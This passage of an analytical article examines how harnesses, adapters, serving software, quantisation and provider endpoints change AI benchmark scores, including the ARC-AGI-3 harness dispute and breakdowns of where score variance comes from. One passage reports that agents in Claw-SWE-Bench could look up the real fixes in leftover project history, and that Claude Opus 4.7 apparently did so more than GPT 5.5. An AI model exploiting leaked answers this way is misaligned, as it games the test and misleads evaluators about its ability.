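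When each connection has several runs, the tester should average each item's outcomes within a connection and then compare the averages across items. Counting repeated runs as extra items would overstate the evidence, as it would in a DIF analysis.

### Two upgrades that work only together

An ablation that changes one component at a time can mislead when the components depend on one another. *How to prevent AI inference stack silent failures* (Red Hat, May 2026) shows by how much in a small experiment with gpt-oss-120b. Red Hat tested two layers of its product OpenShift AI. OGX is a server that gives programs a single OpenAI-compatible interface to many models, and vLLM runs the model. Between two releases of the product, Red Hat had upgraded OGX from version 0.4.2 to 0.7.1 and vLLM from 0.13.0 to 0.18.0. It tested all four combinations of old and new versions on the multi-turn part of the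 Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where the model has to call the right functions over several turns of conversation.

| | Old vLLM | New vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Old OGX | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| New OGX | 43.6% | 51.4% |

Upgrading vLLM alone added 1.2 points. Upgrading OGX alone cost 1.2. If the two effects simply added up, both upgrades together would have left the score at 44.8, but it rose by 6.6 points. The interaction is

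51.4 − 46.0 − 43.6 + 44.8 = 6.6

so it accounts for the entire gain.

An engineer who tried each upgrade separately on the old versions would have kept the new vLLM for a small benefit, rejected the new OGX as harmful and stopped at 46.0. Starting with the new versions and restoring one old component at a time, the same engineer would have kept both upgrades, because the score falls by 5.4 points with the old OGX and by 7.8 with the old vLLM. Adding those drops suggests that the upgrades gained 13.2 points together, twice the true gain of 6.6. Averaging each upgrade's effect over the two starting points gives 2.1 points for OGX and 4.5 for vLLM. These averages add up to the true gain, but nobody would get either one by installing a single upgrade.

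Red Hat does not identify which change produced the interaction. The new OGX may send something that only the new vLLM handles correctly, such as a field for earlier reasoning. Each upgrade spans several versions and many changes, so the experiment narrows the cause only to the pair of packages.

Red Hat also doesn't report repeat runs or confidence intervals. BFCL's multi-turn section normally has 800 items. If two runs of the same configuration disagreed on a fifth of them, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 3 points for a difference between two configurations and between 4 and 5 points for the interaction. On that assumption, the interaction is probably real, but the 1.2-point loss that Red Hat calls a regression could be noise.

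Red Hat sells the product and ran the test itself, and it concludes that customers should want layers that a vendor has tested together. The numbers support that advice, but they equally support testing one's own stack from end to end. The article refers to a fuller benchmark report with baselines that call vLLM directly, but doesn't include their scores. Without a direct score, nobody can tell whether 51.4 per cent is all the model can do or whether OGX still loses points.

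With more components, the number of combinations grows quickly. Four components with two versions each have 16. A tester can start with just ten of these by upgrading each component alone from the old versions, then downgrading each alone from the new versions, and including both starting points. If each component has about the same effect in both directions, interactions are probably small. If the results differ as much as Red Hat's, the tester needs to run the remaining combinations.

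The effect of a component can also depend on the harness around it. Liu and Han switched off private reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the serving software, so the change was identical for all three harnesses. Under mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell, the pass rate on the 45 hard tasks fell by 11 points. Under the other two, it rose by 2 and 3 points, which is well within chance variation. The fall has a p-value of 0.04, which is weak evidence for one of three comparisons.

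### From 19.1 to 73.4 per cent

The largest published adapter effect comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which uses "adapter" to mean software that connects an agent harness to a benchmark. The adapters discussed so far connect a harness to a model. Zheng and colleagues wanted to test general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw on 350 tasks that involve repairing faults in real software projects. They needed an adapter because the grader accepts only a patch, a file that lists the lines to change, while OpenClaw normally finishes with a message to its user.

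They ran OpenClaw with the same model, GLM 5.1, through two such adapters. The bare adapter placed the agent in the project's folder and had the model write the patch as text in its final reply. The full adapter let the model edit the files with its tools, and the benchmark's software then generated the patch by comparing the files before and after. The model solved 67 tasks (19.1 per cent) with the bare adapter and 257 (73.4 per cent) with the full one. A later version of the paper, which reports three reruns of the test, gives 19.3 and 71.2 per cent.

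Most of the gap comes from the format of the patches. With the bare adapter, the grader could not apply 69.1 per cent of them, because a wrong line number or a missing final line break invalidates a patch. With the full adapter, fewer than 1.5 per cent failed this way. About 108 of the bare adapter's patches applied, and 67 of those, or 62 per cent, solved the task. If the rest had applied and succeeded at the same rate, the bare adapter would have scored about 62 per cent, so invalid patches account for up to 43 of the 54 points. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because short, easy changes are the most likely to produce a valid patch.

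Zheng and colleagues warn that the comparison does not isolate single components. The full adapter also prepares the workspace, uses a different prompt and removes stray files from the patch. Some of the test environments still contained the project's later history, where an agent could look up the real repair. Only the full adapter deletes that history, which puts it at a disadvantage.

They tested only the deletion separately. On the 300 tasks in languages other than Python, they ran nine models with and without the later history and kept everything else the same. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 84.7 to 76.7 per cent after the deletion, while GPT 5.5 lost about a point at most and ended at about 78. Opus therefore went from leading by almost six points to trailing by about one. They ran each condition only once, so the final order of the two is uncertain, but an eight-point fall on 300 tasks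 is larger than the usual variation between runs. Opus had apparently used the history more than GPT had. This is a model-adapter interaction caused by a detail that few leaderboard readers would think to check.

### One set of weights behind many endpoints

Open weights allow a broader kind of ablation, in which the tester keeps the model and swaps the whole endpoint, changing many things at once. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open models in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests to providers. It found 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices tended to be close to the developer's, while context length, protocol support, speed and error handling varied much more.

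Li and colleagues note that an interface described as compatible may still return a wrong status code or an empty error message. A harness that uses the status code to decide when to retry may then grade the error as the model's answer. Their study covers the service but does not settle whether the answers are equally good. The researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping.

*Token Arena* (2026) did compare answers from 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b. Scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The gap between the highest and lowest of 19 scores is larger than the typical difference between endpoints, and chance widens it. If all 19 endpoints were identical and each score had a standard error of 2.6 points, the expected gap would still be about 9.5 points. The competition has only 30 problems,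 so the standard error could easily be that large unless each endpoint answers them many times.

A common baseline gives each endpoint something better to be measured against. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the benchmarking company runs each open model on its own hardware with the settings that the developer recommends, and gives that deployment a score of 100 per cent. It then expresses every provider's accuracy as a percentage of the baseline. The index gives equal weight to three tests:

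- 500 function-calling tasks from BFCL, run 3 times
- 250 hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, run 10 times
- 25 questions about long documents, run 25 times

Artificial Analysis calculates a 95 per cent interval from the variation between repeats and marks an endpoint as significantly different if the interval excludes 100 per cent. The interval reflects random variation between runs but not the choice of questions, and another 25 questions about long documents might give a different ratio. The company also mentions no correction for testing many endpoints, and without one we would expect about one false alarm among 20 endpoints identical to the baseline. When an endpoint has several runs from the same day, the company uses the one with the fewest errors, which makes unreliable providers look slightly better than they are.

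The baseline also depends on software. For one model, Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to run the serving program with a corrected tool-call parser. Without the correction, a provider with a working parser might have scored above 100 per cent because the baseline was faulty.

*Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) reports evidence from ordinary use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter automatically checks whether each tool call is valid JSON (a standard data format), names a tool that the request offered, and has arguments that fit that tool's schema. These checks cover billions of calls but catch only errors of form, so a well-formed refund call for the 41-day-old lamp would pass all three. They also miss any call that a parser has lost, since nothing is left to check. OpenRouter therefore also records how often each provider's copy of a model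 calls a tool.

Clark reports that providers of the same model differ significantly more on these measures than standard benchmarks suggest. Customers choose their own providers, so some of the difference could come from the requests each provider receives. OpenRouter tries to limit this by reducing the weight of large customers and comparing providers within a single application. It published only samples of the data, to give its providers time to improve, and it makes money by selling access to those providers. I still expect the main claim to hold, because general knowledge questions don't test the parsers, where many of the known faults occur.

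The results of an endpoint comparison also depend on its date. Six days after gpt-oss-120b was released in August 2025, Artificial Analysis found large differences between its providers' scores. By September, most providers had similar scores. Clark attributes this to providers refining their software, which fits Epoch AI's finding that hosts serve new models worse than established ones.

### Quantisation changes the model

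Fixing the adapter may not close a gap between endpoints, because a provider may have quantised the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. Many models use 16 bits per weight, and providers may cut this to 8 or 4. Rounding the weights changes the probabilities the model assigns to each next token. In the notation of measurement invariance, a faulty adapter changes τ or λ, which relate ability to score. Quantisation can change the ability ξ itself, so a low score from a badly quantised model may be an accurate measurement of that model.

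The damage varies a good deal. OnPrem.ai found that Apertus 1.5 lost almost nothing at 8 bits. But in the 8-billion-parameter version, a 4-bit format in the attention layers (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones) produced invalid numbers instead of probabilities. OnPrem.ai blamed an unusual function in the network that amplifies rounding errors. With DeepSeek 3.1, by contrast, the only provider on OpenRouter that used 4 bits scored close to the others. Some developers release their models in a 4-bit format, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and Artificial Analysis uses that format for its baseline. A provider's "4-bit" label therefore doesn't necessarily mean the provider altered the model.

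An endpoint that does badly on function calling but well on hard questions probably has a parsing or schema fault. Poor results on hard questions are more difficult to diagnose because, according to Artificial Analysis, they could come from quantisation, truncated output or limited reasoning effort.

A crossed experiment separates the effect of quantisation from that of the adapter. The tester runs the weights on one machine at both precisions, each with and without the adapter. Suppose the direct scores are 70 per cent at 16 bits and 67 at 4 bits, and the scores through the adapter are 62 and 59. Quantisation then lowers the score by 3 points and the adapter lowers it by 8. An endpoint that uses both the 4-bit weights and the adapter scores 59, and improving its parser cannot raise that above 67. All four runs must use the same serving program, because Masoudian and colleagues found that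 changing it can also shift scores.

Testers often do not know which precision a provider uses. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a $7.20 audit of 104 endpoints on OpenRouter, where providers declared anything from 4 to 16 bits or declared nothing. Prices for the same model differed by as much as a factor of thirty. The researchers asked each endpoint 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each, and could score 96 of the 104 endpoints. They measured how far each endpoint's distribution of answers was from the pooled answers of the model's other providers on the same day. To see how large a distance chance would produce, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times, and they corrected for the number of endpoints tested.

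One-word answers need no tools or long replies, so parsers and output limits are unlikely to affect them. A test that uses them is therefore a useful first step before a longer ablation. A large distance could still come from quantisation, a hidden system prompt or a changed temperature, among other causes. The test also treats the majority as normal, so if most providers shared a fault, a correct endpoint would appear to be the faulty one.

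Sometimes hosted endpoints cannot run the test at all. The Apertus developers wanted to compare answer quality across five providers, but most of their benchmarks score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer, and several providers have no interface that returns those probabilities. The developers measured the providers' speed and left the quality comparison unresolved.

### When the weights are closed

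Testers outside the company cannot build the direct baseline for a closed model, because they cannot run the weights, read the token sequence that reaches the model or confirm the precision at which it runs. They can still compare two public routes to the same model, as Coffey and Mital did with OpenAI's Responses and Chat Completions interfaces. This ablation measures only the difference between the routes, so it does not detect any loss that both share.

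Testers sometimes check for adapter effects indirectly. Claude Code is built for Anthropic's format, so Liu and Han connected it to other companies' models through a compatibility layer. They reasoned that if the layer was lowering Claude Code's scores, Claude Code should beat the other two harnesses with Claude Opus 5.5, which all three can call natively. On the 45 hard tasks it did not, passing 36, 37 and 36 in three runs while the other harnesses passed 37 and 38. On 391 other tasks it led by about 2 points, which was not significant. These results make it less likely that the layer caused a large loss. But the argument assumes that Claude Code would otherwise suit every model equally well, and Liu and Han's own results include harnesses that raise one model's score and lower another's.

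The tester also has to trust that the model stays the same during the experiment. Even a developer of open models may change what its own service runs. While Liu and Han were working, DeepSeek retired its V4-Flash model and began serving V4.1-Flash under the old name. Liu and Han noticed and treated the two as separate models. Asking a fixed set of short questions before, during and after an ablation, in the manner of *Forty Questions*, would probably reveal such a replacement. The tester would still have to discard any pair with one run before the change and one after it.

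## Neutral and native adapters: which comparison is fair

A developer often offers more than one route to the same closed model, as OpenAI does with its Responses and Chat Completions APIs, so anyone comparing models from several developers has to choose a route for each. The tester can put every model behind the same minimal interface (a neutral adapter) or let each model use the features its developer built for it (a native adapter). In 2026 this choice was publicly disputed over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games on which one model scored 62.7 per cent with a neutral adapter and 99.9 per cent with a native one.

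### The games and the two harnesses

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and then apply them through a series of harder levels. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models, and 55 are reserved for a competition.

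The score depends on how few actions the model needs. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model finishes it in *a*, the model gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. The ratio *h*/*a* is capped at 1.15, later levels count for more than early ones, and no game can score above 100 per cent. The human standard is high enough that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent on the public games, according to an estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

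ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, calls its neutral option the Standard harness. The original prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. The model can therefore include notes for later turns in its reply, but its private reasoning does not carry over. In July 2026, OpenAI found that the harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. One frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 frames, while some games run to several hundred.

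The native option, the Provider Adapter harness, uses the memory features a developer offers with its own model. OpenAI offers two, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier private reasoning available between requests, in a form the tester cannot read, and compaction summarises old context instead of cutting it.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

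In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below half a per cent on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their replays to find out why. That analysis prompted OpenAI to read the attempts of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which thought for a long time before each action and made little progress. OpenAI blamed the harness because it discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. As the game went on, the early moves dropped out of that record too.

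OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses interface, switched on retained reasoning and compaction, and ran the 25 public games again. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

OpenAI says that retaining reasoning improved results and that compaction improved them further, but it gives a score only for the two together. Readers therefore can't tell how much each contributed or whether they depend on each other, as the two Red Hat upgrades did. The experiment also covers only one model, which OpenAI both sells and tested. But the effect itself is no longer in doubt, because ARC Prize found a larger one when it tested OpenAI's next model.

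### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

In September ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games through both harnesses at every reasoning effort the model offers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
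| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |

The worst adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points and cost less. ARC Prize also compared speed, using only the 167 cases, out of a possible 480 counting the public games, in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort through both harnesses. In these cases, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Games that Astra could solve with the Standard harness are probably easier, so the saving on hard games may be different.

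One can apply the levels of invariance to the table by treating the six effort settings as six test-takers, though they share one set of weights. If retaining memory counts as part of the measuring apparatus, scalar invariance fails, because the same model at the same effort scores 36 to 80 points higher through one harness than through the other.

Metric invariance also seems to fail, but the loading could be smaller or larger through the adapter, depending on the scale. In percentage points, the six scores span 45 with the Standard harness and 3 with the adapter. This doesn't show that the adapter nearly removed the benefit of thinking harder, because scores this close to 100 would bunch together whatever the true loading. Converting to log-odds doesn't solve the problem. The adapter scores then have the wider range, 3.5 against 2.1, but most of it comes from the gap between 98.6 and 99.9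 per cent, which is less than the value of one game out of 55.

The scoring rule makes this worse because it caps the ratio h/a at 1.15. A model that needs 17 actions where the human needs 20 earns the same score as a model that needs 10. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, so the adapter could double Astra's action count on some levels without lowering its score. Raw action counts would show these differences and would be a better basis for a metric comparison.

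In the Standard column, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort but only 17.5 per cent with low effort. This odd result bears on configural invariance, the question of whether both harnesses draw on the same abilities. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says that each configuration is run once, without averaging, but a gap of about 18 points is probably too large to be chance. One explanation is that a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort the model reasons privately, and the harness discards that reasoning. If that is right, the Standard score depends partly on where a model writes its reasoning. ARC Prize has not tested this, though the replays would allow it.

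The run without reasoning effort also complicates OpenAI's explanation. If Astra did no private reasoning in that run, there was none to retain, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. In that case, most of the gain at that setting must come from compaction, or simply from seeing more of the game's history. An ablation with only one of the two features switched on would settle this, at a cost of about $20,000 per run.

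### 99.9 against 7.8, and 38.3 against 30.2

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. News outlets compared this with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had printed the comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent.

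The 92-point gap therefore has three parts. Moving from Sol to Astra within the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 points, and giving Astra the adapter at the same maximum effort adds 35.9. The remaining 1.3 come from quoting the best of Astra's six adapter runs, which used high effort instead of maximum. The gap could also be divided by giving Sol the adapter first, but that would require Sol's score on the semi-private games with its memory intact. That score is missing because OpenAI had tried the adapter's two settings with Sol only on the public games.

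The second comparison appeared in July, when The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's score of 38.3 per cent with 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The article mentioned that OpenAI had used a different harness. But the models had also played different games, as Sol was tested on the public ones and Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. Sol ran at maximum effort, while Opus 5 ran only at high effort because, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes, there was little time before the launch.

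Sol's own results show how much the choice of games matters. With the Standard harness it scored 13.3 per cent on the public set and 7.8 on the semi-private set. One can use these scores to estimate what 38.3 on the public set would become on the semi-private set, but the answer depends on the scale:

- Subtracting the same 5.5 points gives 33 per cent, ahead of Opus 5.
- Subtracting the same amount in log-odds gives 25 per cent, behind it.
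- Reducing the score in the same proportion gives 22 per cent, further behind.

So the published scores do not show whether Sol or Opus 5 was better, even if it is fair to run Sol with its memory and Opus 5 with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize's documents conflict on whether the public or semi-private games are harder. The semi-private games are significantly more difficult according to the benchmark's paper, but according to the testing policy, the public games are harder and semi-private scores should be higher. Sol's results fit the paper, so a reader who relied on the policy would correct Sol's score in the wrong direction. The order of difficulty may reverse for stronger models.

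### A reversal in November

The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI appear to swap ranks when the harness changes. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent. That page has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and no harness label, so it confirms only the ranking with adapters, and only by inference. The Standard scores are in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

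| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

Faisal does not label any score as Fable's adapter score, but its 97.7 per cent almost certainly is one, because it is far above Fable's Standard score and the 97.5 per cent in the results column for Argon is Argon's adapter score. In November, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz put Fable's Standard score at 79 per cent. Either figure leaves Fable ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Standard.

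The reversal is uncertain because, although Fable probably does better than GPT-6.2 with the Standard harness, it is nearly unknown which model is better with the adapter. A standard deviation of 40 points in a model's scores on individual games is plausible when many games end near 0 or 100. With that spread, and treating the two sets of results as independent, Fable's 11-point lead on Standard has a 95 per cent interval from about −4 to 26. Comparing the models game by game would probably narrow it. GPT-6.2's lead with the adapter is 2.3 points, little more than a single game could move the average.

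The unequal gains are weaker evidence of a model-adapter interaction than they appear, because scores cannot exceed 100. Fable could have gained at most 18.8 points and Argon at most 50.2, and both gained most of what was available.

The results column also still contains the invalid comparison from September. The scores for GPT-5.6 (7.78) and Opus 5 (30.16) predate the Provider Adapter, while the 99.95 for GPT-6 is an adapter score. ARC Prize says in its policy that it will report the two conditions separately and label each one, but it does not do so on this page.

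### ARC Prize's argument for a shared interface

The case for the Standard harness rests on four premises, which *ARC-AGI-3* and the September post set out between them:

1. The benchmark aims to measure general intelligence, the ability to deal with problems that nobody designed or trained the system to solve.
2. The Standard harness supplies all the information that a player needs to solve each game.
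3. A generally intelligent system could decide for itself what to write down and keep.
4. When every model has the same interface, differences in score come from the models.

The claim about information is true of the game but not of the player's own conclusions. If a model works out privately that the blue block opens the door, it can see that conclusion later only if it wrote it in its reply. ARC Prize would answer that writing it down is part of the task. This is a reasonable standard for a future general intelligence, since a person with no long-term memory could still accomplish a lot by keeping a good diary.

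A high Standard score is strong evidence that a model can both learn the game and keep useful notes. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may have failed at either. In July, Sol's 7.8 per cent looked like an inability to learn unfamiliar games, but OpenAI's experiment suggests that much of the problem was forgetting.

The argument is weaker when models are compared with people. ARC Prize's stated policy is to try to give humans and AI systems exactly the same procedure, and the 100 per cent mark is based on human play. Human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A model that retains its reasoning is therefore closer to their situation than one that keeps only notes. The match is still imperfect, because a model can also retain tens of thousands of cells exactly, which no human player does. But there is some reason to prefer the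 adapter score for judging whether a model learns as efficiently as a person.

ARC Prize's "neutral" interface has also changed. The April paper said that the official leaderboard would use no harness, but software always chose the prompt and trimmed the history, and ARC Prize now calls that software a harness. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it reworded the default prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry notes forward, according to its post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. That is probably an improvement, but Standard scores from before and after the change come from slightly different tests.

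### OpenAI's argument for deployed settings

OpenAI argues that no benchmark measures a model alone, because someone has to choose the interface, the prompt and how to handle long histories. It trains its models to reason with their earlier reasoning in view, and to continue from a summary when a conversation grows too long, which is called compaction. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, run the models the same way. A test that removes both features therefore measures the model under conditions that differ from both its training and its use in those products. OpenAI concludes that people comparing models should rely on evaluations that retain earlier reasoning and use compaction.

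The premises are believable, and ARC Prize's table supports the practical point that the settings matter a great deal, but the premises don't fully support the conclusion. Because OpenAI's models work best with these two features, it makes sense to test OpenAI's models with them. That tells us little about how to test a model whose developer trained it to keep notes in files, or one that has no compaction feature. The general principle would be to run each model as its own developer deploys it, which means the software differs from model to model by design. A comparison under this principle confounds the effect of the model with the effect of the software, so it ranks the combinations of the two that customers buy, but not the models themselves.

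Not all customers use the developer's own products, either. A company that reaches ten models through one shared layer, and loses the reasoning between requests, will get results closer to the Standard column. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the advice it gives developers, which starts with using its newer interface.

Another complaint about the July scores is that the supposedly neutral harness was not neutral even by its own standard. The Decoder raises, but does not settle, the possibility that ARC Prize reached models through an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, Sol and Opus 5 did not receive the same treatment in July, and part of the 22-point gap between them on the semi-private games came from the adapter.

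### Chollet's line

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI by distinguishing benchmark-specific help from general-purpose help. According to The Decoder, he rejects any harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that includes knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every user of the interface can switch on. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but accepted it as long as the settings and costs are reported with the score.

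Before the launch, ARC Prize tested the forbidden kind of harness. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from a team at Duke. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that a handmade harness performs well on games its builders have seen, but that this does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

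Chollet's rule excludes the Duke harness because its builders made it for these games. The result also suggests a reason for the rule, which is that such help carries human insight about particular games. But the builders targeted ls20, ft09 and vc33, not TR87 or BP35. If they had not seen TR87, the harness transferred to that unfamiliar game but failed on another, BP35, which shows uneven transfer rather than no transfer.

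Retained reasoning and compaction do much better on the same test. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on 55 games, so none of them can be like BP35, where the adapter achieves nothing. None of those games is public, and the two features contain no strategy for playing them. This is a better reason to allow the settings than their origin in an API, because it concerns what the settings do rather than who made them.

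A harness built for one benchmark can use a method that seems general. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and plan inside it. Schema reached 95 per cent on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its method resembles scientific procedure, but the researchers built it for ARC-AGI-3, so Chollet's rule excludes it. They also used a stronger setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better score, which raises the total by selection.

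Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score with a toolkit that developers already use for ordinary work. If the toolkit is as general as the company says, it satisfies the spirit of the rule. But the wording does not clearly allow it, because the toolkit is third-party software rather than a setting of a model's interface. The same functions could be allowed if a model's provider offered them as a public setting.

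That boundary is likely to keep moving. In its paper, ARC Prize predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will end up behind the developers' interfaces. It cites chain-of-thought prompting as a precedent, which began outside the model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. ARC Prize also accepts that a model may use tools behind its interface, where a tester cannot see them. So if OpenAI's servers automatically restored earlier reasoning, whatever the request contained, that feature would count as part of the model under the Standard harness. Astra's Standard score could then rise by tens of points with no change to its weights or to ARC Prize's software.

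The condition that nobody developed a setting for the benchmark is also hard to check. A company could tune its summaries on thousands of similar grid games, then offer the tuned version to all its customers. Publishing the settings and costs would not reveal this, but testing on new, unfamiliar tasks might.

### Identical software and equal treatment

Applying the same rule to every model does not guarantee measurement invariance. An exam that bans glasses, for example, applies one rule to every candidate but lowers the marks of only some of them. As with any adapter that discards reasoning, whether the Standard harness is invariant depends on how the ability being measured is defined.

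Suppose the comparison is meant to measure the ability to learn an unfamiliar game with one's memory intact. On the available evidence, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are then nearly equal, scoring 97.7 and 97.5 per cent with their adapters, but they are 31 points apart on Standard. Using identical software for both would put one at an unfair disadvantage, because it would penalise weak note-keeping, which has nothing to do with that ability. No firm verdict is possible, because both adapter scores are near the maximum and Fable may be a much better learner in ways that games this easy cannot show.

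Suppose instead that the ability includes deciding what to remember. Then the 31 points are a real difference, and the adapters hide it by doing part of that work for the model. On this view the Provider Adapter breaks invariance, because a developer's good compaction feature can make up for a model's poor judgement about its own notes.

Equal budgets, another rule that looks neutral, would favour the models that waste the fewest tokens under the chosen harness. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs cost more than that, so ARC Prize evidently did not apply the limit, but it has announced a hard maximum per game. A strict limit would cut off more of Astra's Standard runs than of its adapter runs and widen the gap between the two columns.

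ARC Prize says that one of its two harnesses measures how models compare under the same minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed. I think this is right as a matter of policy, but it leaves open whether the scores reflect two distinct abilities or one ability measured with different amounts of interference. If there are two, some models should be reliably good at one and worse at the other. Four models have published scores in both conditions, if one counts GPT-6 Astra, and their rankings in the two conditions agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.4. With so few models, and adapter scores all between 97 and 100, this correlation tells us almost nothing about whether there are two abilities.

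Harder games would help most, because they would lower the adapter scores to a range where models can differ. Testers could also ask a model to copy its private conclusions into its visible reply before each move. If the Standard score then rose nearly to the adapter score, that would mean the Standard harness mainly measures whether the model writes down what it knows. If the gap stayed large, the model would seem to lack skill at choosing what to keep, which the Standard harness would be measuring and the adapter would not. If the gap closed for some models but not others, the same Standard score would mean different things for different models.

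## How large harness effects are beside model differences and noise

On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by at least 36 points. Effects on other benchmarks are usually smaller, and researchers disagree about how they compare with the differences between models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) found that harnesses produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as models did. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) found that model effects covered a range 5.2 times as wide as harness effects. Both results can be correct because each depends on the models, harnesses and tasks the researchers chose.

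### Dividing the variance

Models P and Q from the crossed design scored 65 and 66 directly, and 52 and 63 through the adapter. Each model's average is 3 points from the overall average, each connection's average is 4 points away, and the interaction shifts every score by another 2.5 points. Their squares are 9, 16 and 6.25, which add up to 31.25, the variance of the four scores. The model therefore accounts for 29 per cent of the variance, the connection for 51 per cent and the interaction for 20 per cent.

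With only one run per combination of model and harness, random variation between runs cannot be separated from the interaction. Repeated runs add a fourth part to the division, the variation of individual runs around their combination's average.

*MedicalHarness* gives the most complete breakdown of variance of this kind. It tested five open-weight models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every combination attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 attempts in total. The table shows the percentage of the variance from each component.

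| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Finding facts in long patient records | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Multi-step work on clinical data | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Using hospital web portals | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

The harness and the interaction together account for an average of 24 per cent of the variance, but some of that is also luck, because an average of three runs is still partly random. The run-to-run share is calculated from 50 independent differences (two for each of the 25 combinations) and the interaction share from 16. Luck alone would give the interaction a share of about 18.2 × 16/50 = 5.8 per cent, half of what the table shows. For the multi-step data work, where models rarely succeed, luck would produce 12.7 of the interaction's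 14.1 per cent. Correcting both the harness and interaction shares for luck reduces their combined share of the variance from 24 to about 17 per cent.

### Running the same harness again

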